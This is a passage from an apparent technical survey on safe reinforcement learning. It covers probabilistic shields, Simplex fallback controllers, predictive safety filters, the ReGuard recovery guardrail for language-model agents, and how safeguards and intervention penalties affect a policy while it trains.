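Limiting the risk of each decision does not limit the risk of a whole episode, which is also true of the threshold in Recovery RL. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions, and at each one it can take a shortcut with a 2% risk of an accident or a longer route with no risk. A shield with a 5% limit allows every shortcut, but a robot that takes all ten has a $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%, chance of an accident.

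*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on total risk and leave alone every policy that meets the limit. Suppose a delivery robot is sent north or south with equal probability. Each route has a shortcut with a 20% risk of a crash, and the limit for the whole trip is 10%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the north, or only in the south, has a total risk of 10%, which is acceptable. A policy that takes the shortcut whichever way the robot is sent has a risk of 20%. If the robot goes north and proposes the shortcut, its actions so far don't show whether it would also have taken the shortcut in the south. A shield that allows both shortcuts would therefore let some policies exceed the limit, and a shield that blocks either one would interfere with an acceptable policy.

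Their most useful shields start by allowing only the safest actions and then allow more. The shield considers the agent's past choices one at a time, and accepts a new one only if the riskiest policy it would then allow still meets the limit. The order in which it considers them affects which ones it accepts. If the delivery robot proposes the northern shortcut first, the shield accepts it and cannot also accept the southern one without exceeding the limit.

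Heck and colleagues measured how many of an agent's choices such a shield allowed. The agent in this table was trained for reward alone and ignored safety:

| Task | No risk allowed | Total risk up to 5% | Total risk up to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a pit | 2% | 2% | 97% |
| Power management | 77% | 85% | 91% |
| Drone delivery | 21% | 26% | 66% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 16% | 26% | 74% |

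The shield met the limit in every case, but a simpler shield that limited the added risk of each decision did not. In the power management task, the simpler shield allowed every choice even when the limit was 1%, and the agent failed 48% of the time. The table measures how much freedom of choice the agent had, not how well it did the task. The corridor result is less impressive than it looks, because the unprotected agent's risk there was 12.5%, already within the 20% limit. A version of the shield that started without any recorded choices and loosened after each episode allowed nearly as many choices.

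*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dilemma by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states each time it acts. The delivery robot could assign a risk of 20% to the north and 0% to the south, which averages 10%. The shield would then allow the northern shortcut and block the southern one. A robot that prefers the southern shortcut can divide the budget the other way. The paper proves that, under some conditions, the shield enforces the total limit while still allowing the agent to earn almost as much reward as any policy that meets the limit.

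### When the model changes or is unknown

A fixed model becomes too strict or too lax when the environment changes. Suppose the maximum inflow $q$ of the water tank depends on the pressure in the pipes, which a sensor measures. If the pressure stays constant for three seconds, the highest safe level for opening the valve is $99 - 3q$, which is 96 litres when $q$ is 1, 93 when it is 2 and 90 when it is 3. A shield that uses this formula becomes less strict when the pressure falls and stricter when it rises. Brorholt and colleagues mention earlier shields that adapt to changing parameters in this way, but they need the environment's equations.

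If the dynamics are hidden, a program can infer a finite model from the agent's experience during training and build new shields from it. Heck and colleagues call this dynamic shielding. New data can tighten the shield by revealing a danger, or loosen it by showing that two situations the model grouped together are different. The shield may fail to block a danger that has not yet appeared in the data.

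Often the designer can list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. The obvious solution is to estimate these from data, but an estimate from a few trials may be far too low. A *robust shield* calculates a range for each probability and assumes the worst value in it. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the range at the estimated probability plus or minus a margin:

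$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded trials of the action and $\tau$ is the accepted probability that the true value lies outside the range. Suppose 4% of the trials ended in a crash, $\tau$ is 0.001 and the shield's limit is 10%. With 100 trials, the margin is 19.5 percentage points, so the worst case is 23.5% and the shield blocks the action. With 10,000 trials, the worst case is about 6% and the shield allows the action. If the observed crash rate stays at 4%, the action becomes acceptable after about 1,060 trials.

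A robust shield is therefore more restrictive than one based on the plain estimate, but becomes less restrictive with more data. Galesloot and colleagues studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of records. They added the shield to two existing algorithms and ran each experiment 1,000 times. With little data, the shielded versions generally did better, both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a maze with two ghosts, the average result in the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average across all unshielded runs.

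However, in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a grid with holes, shielded agents with small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With more data they did as well as the unshielded agents, so their caution was due to missing data. The shield was not the only cause of the failure, since the unshielded agents with little data also never reached the goal, and they took unsafe actions too.

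Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found the same pattern in three other environments, using a simulator to collect up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, their robust shield was so restrictive that the agent earned less reward than it could have. In a slippery version of Pacman, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the safety limit. With more samples, the shield became less restrictive and the reward approached what an agent could earn with the true probabilities. Agents with shields based on plain estimates often earned more when data was limited, but they frequently missed the required level of safety. Each result is an average of only three training runs, with 15 test episodes to measure safety, so small differences mean little.

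### Learning the probabilities behind the shield

Brorholt and colleagues had no separate simulator or data set, and their agent collects data while it learns the task. Every 1,000 episodes, a program updates the ranges and builds a new shield. At first almost every action could be dangerous, so the shield allows only actions close to the safest one. It allows more actions as the ranges narrow.

As with false alarms in Recovery RL, a tight shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would loosen it, because an untried action looks as bad as one that has proved dangerous. To counter this, the agent ignores the shield on 5% of steps and chooses at random from all actions. When the researchers restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five tasks, including Gravity. The method reduces excess caution by accepting some unprotected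 actions, which would be hard to justify where a single failure is intolerable.

Even so, the learned shield remained very cautious. In Gravity, with a lookahead of 100 steps, it earned a reward of 8.27 with 4.0% of episodes unsafe, while a shield that used the true probabilities earned 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe. Both shields had the same safety limit, so having to learn the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

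An *optimistic* shield instead assumes the best value in each range. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. An optimistic shield starts loose and tightens as the agent discovers dangers. Robust shields are stricter, but they did not lead to safer policies in a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane. The agent found a mediocre route early on and visited it often, which made it look safer than the alternatives. The robust shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed.

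Rebuilding the shield more often did not reliably help either. In Gravity, updating it every 250 episodes gave a reward of −2.32 and no unsafe episodes, while updating it every 2,000 gave a reward of 12.92, with 8.2% of episodes unsafe. In a task where an ant had to get past a predator, the more frequent updates lowered the reward from 6.06 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7%. Each new shield changes which actions the agent can take, so the agent has to adapt its policy again.

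## Handing control to a fallback controller and giving it back

A shield needs a model that covers every relevant outcome. A designer without such a model may still have one controller they trust, such as a routine that brakes to a stop. The *Simplex architecture*, which control engineers developed in the 1990s, uses that controller as a safeguard. A high-performance *advanced controller* normally runs the system, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. A simpler *baseline controller* can keep the system safe if it takes over in time, and a *decision module* switches between the two. When the advanced controller is a learned policy, it is the task policy, the baseline controller is the fallback controller, and the decision module is the monitor.

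### When to switch

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system safe from there on. The decision module switches to the fallback when the proposed action would lead to an unrecoverable state. If only a swerve could still prevent a crash, the state belongs to the safe set, but a fallback that only brakes cannot recover from it.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give the condition for a small simulated rover whose fallback begins by braking to a stop. A state is recoverable if

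$$l_{min} \ge d_{safe} + \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}} + \epsilon$$

Here $l_{min}$ is the smallest reading from the rover's 32 distance sensors, $d_{safe}$ is the distance it must keep from obstacles (0.2 metres), $v$ is its speed and $a_{max}$ is its maximum deceleration (1.6 metres per second squared). The last term, 0.01 metres, allows for obstacles that stick out between two sensors. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.64/3.2 = 0.2 metres to stop, so the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away.

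The decision module also has to allow for its own reaction time. It checks every 0.1 seconds, and at top speed the rover covers 0.08 metres between checks. A rover heading straight for an obstacle can therefore hold its speed until the next check only if it is at least 0.49 metres away. The table shows how slower reactions would shrink the usable region:

| Time between checks | Distance needed to hold 0.8 m/s | Highest speed it can hold at 0.4 m from an obstacle |
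|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 0.41 m | 0.78 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.49 m | 0.64 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 0.32 m/s |

The rover's decision module simulates the action that the task policy proposes. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a stricter rule for groups of robots. Each robot switches to its fallback if any possible action could lead to an unrecoverable state by the next check, so the fallback may take over near a neighbour even when the task policy proposes to move away. To limit these takeovers, they designed the fallback to reach safer states as quickly as possible, which reduces the margin it needs. In a simulated flock of 15 robots, the fallback was in control only 2.47% of the time on average. The flock settled into formation after about 18 seconds, compared with about 40 without the safeguard, but this comparison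 used a single starting position.

With a well-designed switching condition, the fallback can take over very late. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) tests a method called BC-Simplex on a simulated microgrid, a small local power network. BC-Simplex uses a function $h$, much like a control barrier function, that is positive only where the fallback can keep the system safe. At each step, the decision module predicts the next value of $h$ and subtracts the largest possible prediction error. It switches to the fallback if the result is zero or less, or if the system is too close to its operating limits for the error bound to hold.

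The voltage from the microgrid's solar panels had to stay within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts, so the upper limit was 0.4944 kilovolts. To see how early the fallback took over, the researchers used a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. Over 100 runs, BC-Simplex switched to the fallback at an average of 0.4921 kilovolts, about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have exceeded the limit.

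### When to give control back

In the classical form of Simplex, the fallback stays in control permanently or until a person turns the advanced controller back on. A single false alarm can then make the system cautious for the rest of its mission. Suppose a task policy triggers one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average, and a mission lasts 10,000 steps. The fallback will be in control for about 90% of the mission if it never gives control back, but for only about 1% if it does so 10 steps after each alarm.

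If control returns as soon as the alarm stops, the task policy may repeat the same proposal and immediately trigger another alarm. Designers therefore set a stricter condition for giving control back to the task policy than for letting it keep control. Phan and colleagues' rover switches to the fallback at up to 0.49 metres from an obstacle, but returns control to the task policy only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. With the extra distance, at least four more steps must pass before another switch. For systems without a simple distance rule, Phan and colleagues simulate the task policy for a number of steps and return control only if it would not trigger an alarm during those steps.

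A fixed waiting time is simpler, but it can keep the fallback in control longer than necessary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a safeguard for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its planned path. In more than a million simulations, the fallback strayed at most 0.681 metres from the path when it started in a recoverable state. They subtracted 0.05 metres for reaction time, leaving 0.631 metres. In the slowest of the relevant simulations, the fallback took 12.45 seconds to settle back onto the path, so they made the robot wait that long after every switch before returning control.

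On a track with sharp corners, the learned policy alone averaged 0.730 metres per second but strayed up to 1.375 metres from the path. The safeguard cut the largest deviation to 0.708 metres and the average speed to 0.492 metres per second. The fallback alone averaged 0.490, so the safeguard removed almost all of the learned policy's speed advantage. The waiting time of 12.45 seconds helps to explain this, because the robot covers about 6 metres in that time at the fallback's maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second, and the straight sections were only 7.5 or 10 metres long. On a gently curving track, the safeguard did not slow the robot. Jäger and colleagues blame the lost speed on both the long wait and an overly cautious estimate of the recoverable region. That estimate was still not cautious enough for the sharpest corners, where a badly trained policy with the same safeguard strayed up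 to 0.936 metres.

BC-Simplex instead uses the current state to determine when to return control. It switches back when $h$ is large enough to stay positive for at least $m$ more steps at its current rate of change and the system is far enough from its operating limits. The learned controller never triggered a switch to the fallback in ordinary runs, so Damare and colleagues searched for small disturbances to its inputs that would make it fail. They found 19, and the fallback prevented a violation in every case. With $m$ between 2 and 4, BC-Simplex returned control after an average of 7 to 19 steps, or at most about 0.06 seconds. Returning control early was worthwhile because, in one set-up, the fallback took about 50% longer than the learned controller to bring the voltage to its target.

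### Retraining the task policy while the fallback is in charge

If the task policy hasn't changed when it gets control back, it may make the same mistake again. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains it while the fallback is in control. The task policy keeps proposing actions, and the program simulates each one for a single step instead of carrying it out. A proposal that would have triggered a switch to the fallback receives a large penalty, and any other proposal receives the ordinary task reward. Phan and colleagues chose not to train the policy to imitate the fallback because this could make the policy perform worse.

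They tested this on the rover, which had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. Its policy had already trained for 5 million steps. They then ran it with the safeguard from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and was in charge for a total of 70,974 steps, or about 16 seconds per affected run. Each of those steps provided one update to the policy. The researchers then tested different versions of the policy without the safeguard, from the same 1,000 starting points, and ended a run when the policy proposed an unrecoverable action:

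| Updates during retraining | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

The retrained policy was both safer and more successful. Continuing the original training for another 3 million steps helped much less. But the number of runs that ended without an arrival or an alarm rose from 35 to 50 before it fell to 22. The penalty for triggering a switch was 20,000, twice the reward for reaching the target, so the policy may have acted hesitantly for a while. Stopping after 50,000 updates would have produced a policy that was safer than the original but ran out of time more often.

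A second test involved an artificial pancreas, a device that delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the device cannot remove insulin from the body, so the fallback switches off the pump. The classical rule would be harmful here because blood sugar would keep rising if the pump stayed off permanently. Returning control is therefore needed for the patient's safety as well as for good performance.

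Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained policy. The fallback took over during 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the policies without the fallback, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The retrained policy's average return was 2.9 times the original's, mostly because its runs lasted 2.3 times as long. Each test run stopped at the first unrecoverable state. The return per step rose by about a quarter.

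Returning control quickly reduces the performance lost under the fallback, but the microgrid tests show that it also leaves less time for learning. With $m = 2$, the fallback ran for only 40 to 56 steps in total per set-up, and the retrained controllers still failed on some of the disturbances. With $m = 3$ or 4, it ran for 70 to 128 steps, and the retrained controllers handled all of them.

### Checking for a way back to safety

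A stopping distance is easy to calculate for a rover but not for a walking robot, so *model predictive shielding* uses an implicit monitor, which simulates the fallback. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019), the monitor accepts an action only if the simulated fallback then reaches a known safe state, such as standing upright at rest, within a set number of steps and without breaking a limit on the way. Otherwise the fallback acts for one step, and the monitor checks the task policy's next proposal. A running robot may therefore only have to slow down a little before the task policy takes over again.

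A longer simulation lets the monitor permit more actions. The car in the cliff example slows by 5 metres per second every second and counts as safe once it has stopped. If the simulation covers 2 seconds, it can confirm a stop only from speeds of up to 10 metres per second, so the monitor would reject any higher speed, even if the cliff were a kilometre away. A simulation of 4 seconds raises the limit to 20 metres per second. Better brakes would also raise the limit, since the car could stop from a higher speed in the same time.

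If the fallback can only hold a resting robot still, the monitor never lets the robot move. Bastani tested a similar case on a cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. One safeguard could only steady the pole when it was already nearly balanced. The other had a learned recovery policy and looked 100 steps ahead. Both always kept the pole within its limits, but the cart hardly moved with the first safeguard.

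Even the better safeguard earned less reward than the unprotected policy. In runs of normal length, the unprotected policy was perfectly safe, so the safeguards had no failures to prevent. But when the runs were five times as long as those in training, the unprotected policy was almost never safe, while both safeguards prevented every failure.

A *predictive safety filter* searches for a new fallback at each step instead of relying on a fixed one. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), an optimisation program looks for any sequence of actions that stays within the limits and ends in a known safe set. As in a safety layer, the first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one. If the program finds no new sequence, the system follows the rest of the previous one, which still leads to safety. The filter permits more actions than a fixed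 braking routine would, because it can use any route back to safety.

The filter has to allow for errors in its model, which matter more the further ahead it predicts. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits with each step of the plan. In their pendulum test, the limits were about 38% tighter at the end of the 20-step plan than at the start. A longer plan can reach safety from more states, but it has to fit within narrower limits. In the test, a learning program had to swing the pendulum from hanging down to upright without overshooting by more than 5 degrees. It learned to do this in eight attempts, about 30 seconds of movement, without a violation. The filter intervened less often as the model became more accurate.

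In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger warn that small deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution. This second problem guides the system back to states where the original filter works.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to systems with random disturbances. A more recent version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), learns the model from data and accepts states from which recovery is highly probable. Running this check at every step takes up most of the training time. Bastani suggests treating a state as unrecoverable if the program runs out of time, which is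 safe but means that a slower computer rejects more actions.

### Fallbacks that stop and fallbacks that keep working

Stopping is the most common fallback because it is easy to verify, but it can leave a robot stuck in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) keep the stopping fallback for the safety check, but the robot stops only if a planner finds no safe alternative. When the monitor rejects an action, the planner searches five steps ahead for the sequence with the highest total reward, including the task policy's estimate of the reward after those steps. It considers only states from which the robot could still stop safely.

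They compared this with ordinary model predictive shielding in simulated tasks with moving obstacles. In some, one or two rotating circular walls surrounded the goal, each with a small gap. The table shows the results for a robot that could accelerate in any direction. The last column is for an agent without a safeguard that received a penalty for unsafe steps:

| Task | Interventions per episode, stopping | Interventions per episode, planning | Return, stopping | Return, planning | Return, penalty only |
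|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 | −5.0 |
| One wall | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 | −2.1 |
| Two walls | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 | −3.6 |
| Two thick walls | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 | −4.1 |

With two thick walls, the stopping fallback pushed the robot back whenever it tried to enter the first gap. Most of these robots still could not get past the first wall by the end of training. The number of interventions often rose during training because the task policy learned to head more directly for the goal and repeatedly ran into the same obstacle. With the planner, the robot sometimes got through the gap early in training, so the task policy could learn what to do on the other side.

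The agents trained with a penalty averaged less than one unsafe step per episode in these four tasks, but they never earned a positive return. Banerjee and colleagues attribute this to the harsh penalties, which taught the agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. The stopping fallback did better than the penalty in all four tasks, so even a crude safeguard reduced the excess caution. In the hardest task, however, much of that caution moved from the task policy to the fallback.

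The planner's advantage was smaller with a two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where it needed 105 interventions per episode, compared with 145 for stopping, and the return rose only from 6.3 to 7.4. The method also assumes a perfect model without randomness. Planning averaged 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 8 metres in that time. A real system would need a faster planner or a larger margin, and a larger margin would reduce the freedom that planning provides.

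### Recovery instead of refusal in language models

Guardrails for language models mostly work by blocking outputs that a classifier flags as unsafe. This is also a fallback that stops, which can be dangerous when the model is controlling something. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its next command does not prevent the crash. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) presents ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces the dangerous command with a better one.

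ReGuard is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It learns to estimate how close the system will come to failure if the system takes a given action and then acts as safely as it can. ReGuard uses this estimate both to monitor the system and to choose the recovery action. In the main test, a simulated vehicle had to drive past obstacles. ReGuard received only a written description of the scene and chose between steering left, steering right and going straight. When ReGuard made every decision, the vehicle reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the vehicle's true position reached the goal in 85.2%.

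The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three other language models and compared it with LlamaGuard, an existing classifier they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended as soon as it raised an alarm. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected models. Adding a recovery policy to LlamaGuard did not help much because its alarms often came too late. It had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models because its monitor and recovery policy had learned together.

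ReGuard's mistakes were mostly too permissive. It rejected only about 1% of the actions after which the best possible driver could have stayed safe, but it identified only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its fallback. A monitor with a more accurate estimate would have to intervene earlier, unless the fallback also improved.

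In another test, ReGuard could only give written advice to a language model acting as the driver. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the driver. Its advice raised the share of successful runs from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. Runs in which the car neither failed nor reached the goal rose from 0.4% to 10.4%, so part of the drop in failures came from unfinished runs. When the driver responded only to urgent warnings, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and unfinished runs became less common.

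A shopping test with a $50 budget used only eight starting carts, too few to prove much. ReGuard kept the total within budget for seven of them, as did the much larger model GPT-4o without special training. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. Such simulators exist for driving, but not yet for many of the tasks people give to language models.

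## Training the task policy with the safeguard running

ReGuard protected language models that had already finished training. When the task policy is still learning, a safeguard also changes the data it learns from, because the result of a step may come from an action that the policy never proposed. Several studies have attributed slower learning and worse final performance to safeguards. Oh and colleagues show when least-restrictive safeguards need not worsen final performance.

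### The separation theorem

The proof compares two versions of the same task. In the safe version, the policy may choose only actions that leave the system able to stay safe forever. In the filtered version, the policy may propose any action, and a least-restrictive safeguard $\phi$ replaces each unsafe proposal with a safe action.

Such a safeguard prevents failures whatever the learning algorithm does. As with shields, algorithms that converge in ordinary environments still converge in the filtered version. If the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then the policy and the safeguard together achieve a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

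The main step of the proof is short. The best achievable value in the filtered version satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\left\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

and in the safe version it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_{a \in A_{safe}(s)}\left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')] \right\}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, $s'$ is the next state and $A_{safe}(s)$ is the set of safe actions. As the proposal $a$ ranges over all actions, the executed action $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly $A_{safe}(s)$, so the two maximums are equal. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the best value is the same in both versions.

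Suppose a robot at a junction can turn left, which is worth 3, or right, which is worth 5. Going straight could cause a crash, so if the agent proposes it, the safeguard turns the robot left instead. That proposal is therefore worth 3, and turning right is still best, as it would be if going straight weren't an option. The safeguard's choice of substitute doesn't affect the best achievable result, but it can affect how quickly the agent finds it.

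The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the environment, the rewards and the safeguard do not change over time. This last assumption rules out a safeguard that is still learning, as in Recovery RL. The algorithm must also explore enough with the safeguard running to meet its usual conditions for convergence. The same safeguard must stay in place after training, because the policy may still propose unsafe actions and rely on the safeguard to correct them.

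The most demanding assumption is that the safeguard is least-restrictive. If it allows a smaller set of actions, the same argument shows that the agent can do no better than the best policy within that set. For a safeguard that accepts only states of rest, that policy is to stand still. The theorem also applies only to the end of training, and Oh and colleagues leave open how quickly an agent learns with a safeguard running.

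### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed point inside a walled square with four pillars. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving fast and close to the edge of a circle, and must not cross the surrounding walls. They trained each method five times, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

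The experiments compared two safeguards that shared a learned fallback policy. The value safeguard uses a neural network to assess whether the proposed action is safe. The rollout safeguard simulates the action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback, and accepts the action only if the car comes almost to rest without hitting anything. The baselines were CPO and an ordinary algorithm, SAC, whose episodes ended at the first violation.

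The rollout safeguard allowed no violations in either task. The value safeguard allowed some, because its network makes mistakes, but fewer than either baseline. On Goal, both safeguards led to about the same final return as SAC. CPO was far behind after 100,000 steps and caught up only with much more training. On Circle, agents with the rollout safeguard learned fastest and earned the highest return. Oh and colleagues suggest that an unprotected car trying to go fast there hits the walls, so the safeguard prevents crashes that would waste training. On Goal, the shortest route often avoids the obstacles anyway.

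The zero violations depend on the fact that nothing but the car moves in these tasks. A stationary car therefore stays safe indefinitely, and the rollout safeguard always has a valid state in which to end its simulation. An aircraft in flight or a robot in mid-stride cannot stay safe by stopping where it is. The violation counts also exclude any violations during the fallback's training, which took 2 million steps, 20 times as many as the Goal task. Neither baseline used a large fixed penalty, so the tests do not show directly that a safeguard prevents the freezing that heavy penalties can cause.

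### Action aliasing

The theorem guarantees that a good policy exists with the safeguard running, but an algorithm may have trouble finding it. The warehouse robot, for example, has a charging point 0.8 metres ahead and a wall just over 1 metre ahead. A safeguard that projects actions changes proposed speeds of 1.2 and 1.8 to 1.0. Because of this action aliasing, both proposals take the robot to the wall and earn the same reward, although 1.2 is closer to the ideal speed of 0.8.

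Many algorithms improve a policy with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action. They shift the policy's output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Suppose reaching the charging point is worth 10 and ending up at the wall is worth 4. An accurate critic would give every speed above 1.0 the value 4. Because its estimate doesn't change with speed in that range, a policy that proposes 1.8 gets no signal to slow down.

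Markgraf and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a safeguard projects onto a convex safe set. With several action components, the safeguard replaces all unsafe proposals on a line at right angles to the edge of the set with the same safe action. The learner therefore loses all information about that direction, which is the one it needs to return to the safe set. In practice, a neural network critic tends to smooth over the sharp corner at 1.0, and this error can help because the critic's estimates may then slope in the right direction on both sides.

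### Correcting in the environment or in the policy

In the example so far, the safeguard is part of the environment: the learner sees only its own proposals and their results. A designer can instead make the safeguard the last layer of the policy. The critic then judges only corrected actions, and the algorithm passes the training signal back through the correction using the chain rule:

$$\frac{dQ}{da} = \frac{dQ}{d\tilde a}\cdot\frac{d\tilde a}{da}$$

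Here $a$ is the proposed speed, $\tilde a$ the corrected speed and $Q$ its value. The critic's estimates now show that slowing down from a corrected speed of 1.0 would help. In the example, slowing to 0.8 raises the value from 4 to 10, so $dQ/d\tilde a$ is about −30. But changing the proposal from 1.8 to 1.7 leaves the corrected speed at 1.0, so $d\tilde a/da$ is zero and the policy gets no gradient. A robot moving diagonally towards a wall would still get a gradient for its speed along the wall, but in a corner it would get none.

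The best achievable value is the same whether the safeguard is part of the policy or part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the training updates are also identical for algorithms with stochastic policies and a critic that estimates only the value of states. The two designs differ for deterministic policies, which always propose the same action in the same state. The critic's smoothing can help when the safeguard is part of the environment, but a better critic doesn't restore the training signal when the safeguard is part of the policy.

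They tested this with a deterministic algorithm, TD3, on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. Each set-up had seven training runs. The table shows average returns, and higher (less negative) is better. The "best" columns show the best result among the weights they tried for an intervention penalty or for a similar training term inside the policy:

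| Task | In the environment, no penalty | In the environment, best penalty | In the policy, no extra term | In the policy, best extra term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Putting the safeguard inside the policy without an extra term did clearly worse on three tasks, partly because some runs never converged. Adding the right term made up for this, but the comparison slightly favors this approach because the last column shows the best of eight results for each task, while the penalty column shows the best of four.

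Those eight results came from two kinds of term. The simpler kind measures how far the current proposal is from its correction. It can push the proposal to the edge of the safe set but no further, and it doesn't account for later corrections. The other kind uses an additional critic, trained to predict the total size of all future corrections, so the policy can learn to stay well inside the safe set. The critic did better in the balancing and energy tasks, while the simpler term did better in navigation, where the best safe action is usually on the edge of that set.

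### When an intervention penalty helps

An intervention penalty is the usual remedy when the safeguard is part of the environment. Markgraf and colleagues subtract $w\,(a-\tilde a)^2$ from the reward, where $w$ is a weight. With $w = 1$, the warehouse robot loses 0.64 for proposing 1.8 and 0.04 for proposing 1.2, so training now favors lower speeds. A fixed deduction for every intervention would penalize both proposals equally.

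Penalties that depend on the size of the correction can also shrink as the agent improves. Suppose a robot earns 10 for getting through a doorway and, early in training, needs 12 corrections of 0.5 on the way. With $w = 2$, the penalties total 12 × 2 × 0.5² = 6, so the robot still gains 4 by going through. Once its corrections shrink to 0.1, the total falls to 0.24. With $w = 4$, however, the early penalties total 12, so the robot does better by staying outside and learns to avoid the doorway, as it would with a heavy crash penalty.

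Markgraf and colleagues report that agents in earlier work often did better with proportional penalties than with constant ones or none. They add that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig confirmed this on real quadrotor drones in *Safety Filtering While Training*. Oh and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that a safeguard during training can speed up learning. They also cite it among studies in which policies that did not account for their safeguard kept proposing unsafe actions, which made the system "chatter" between the proposed and corrected actions.

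The detailed results of Markgraf and colleagues show how much the effect of a penalty varies. Each cell below gives the average return, followed by the average number of interventions per episode in brackets. A2C is an algorithm with a random policy:

| Task and algorithm | No penalty | $w = 0.1$ | $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, TD3 | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −42.8 (46) |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 (170) | −32.9 (1) | −156.4 (39) |
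| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 (0) | −13.2 (0) | −45.5 (0) |
| Building energy, TD3 | −16.1 (17) | −18.7 (3) | −20.9 (0) |
| Navigation, A2C | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −56.1 (100) |

The penalty worked as intended on the drone and, at a low weight, for A2C on the pendulum. In both tasks, the best states are in the middle of the safe set, so proposed actions that need no correction also earn more reward. For TD3 on the pendulum, almost no interventions were left to prevent, and the penalty only made the agent worse.

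The energy task looks like a case of learned avoidance. The interventions disappeared, but the return also fell, plausibly because saving electricity sometimes means letting the building approach its temperature limits, and the penalised agent kept away from them. A designer who tracked only interventions would have considered this a success. Results varied a lot between episodes, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

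In navigation, a heavier penalty led to more interventions. An obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, and the shortest safe path runs along the edge of what the safeguard allows. Because the penalty depends on the size of the corrections, the agent may have learned to trigger many small ones and progress much more slowly. Markgraf and colleagues recommend leaving the safeguard in the environment without a penalty as a strong starting point, especially where a suitable penalty weight is hard to find.

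### Ending the episode at an intervention

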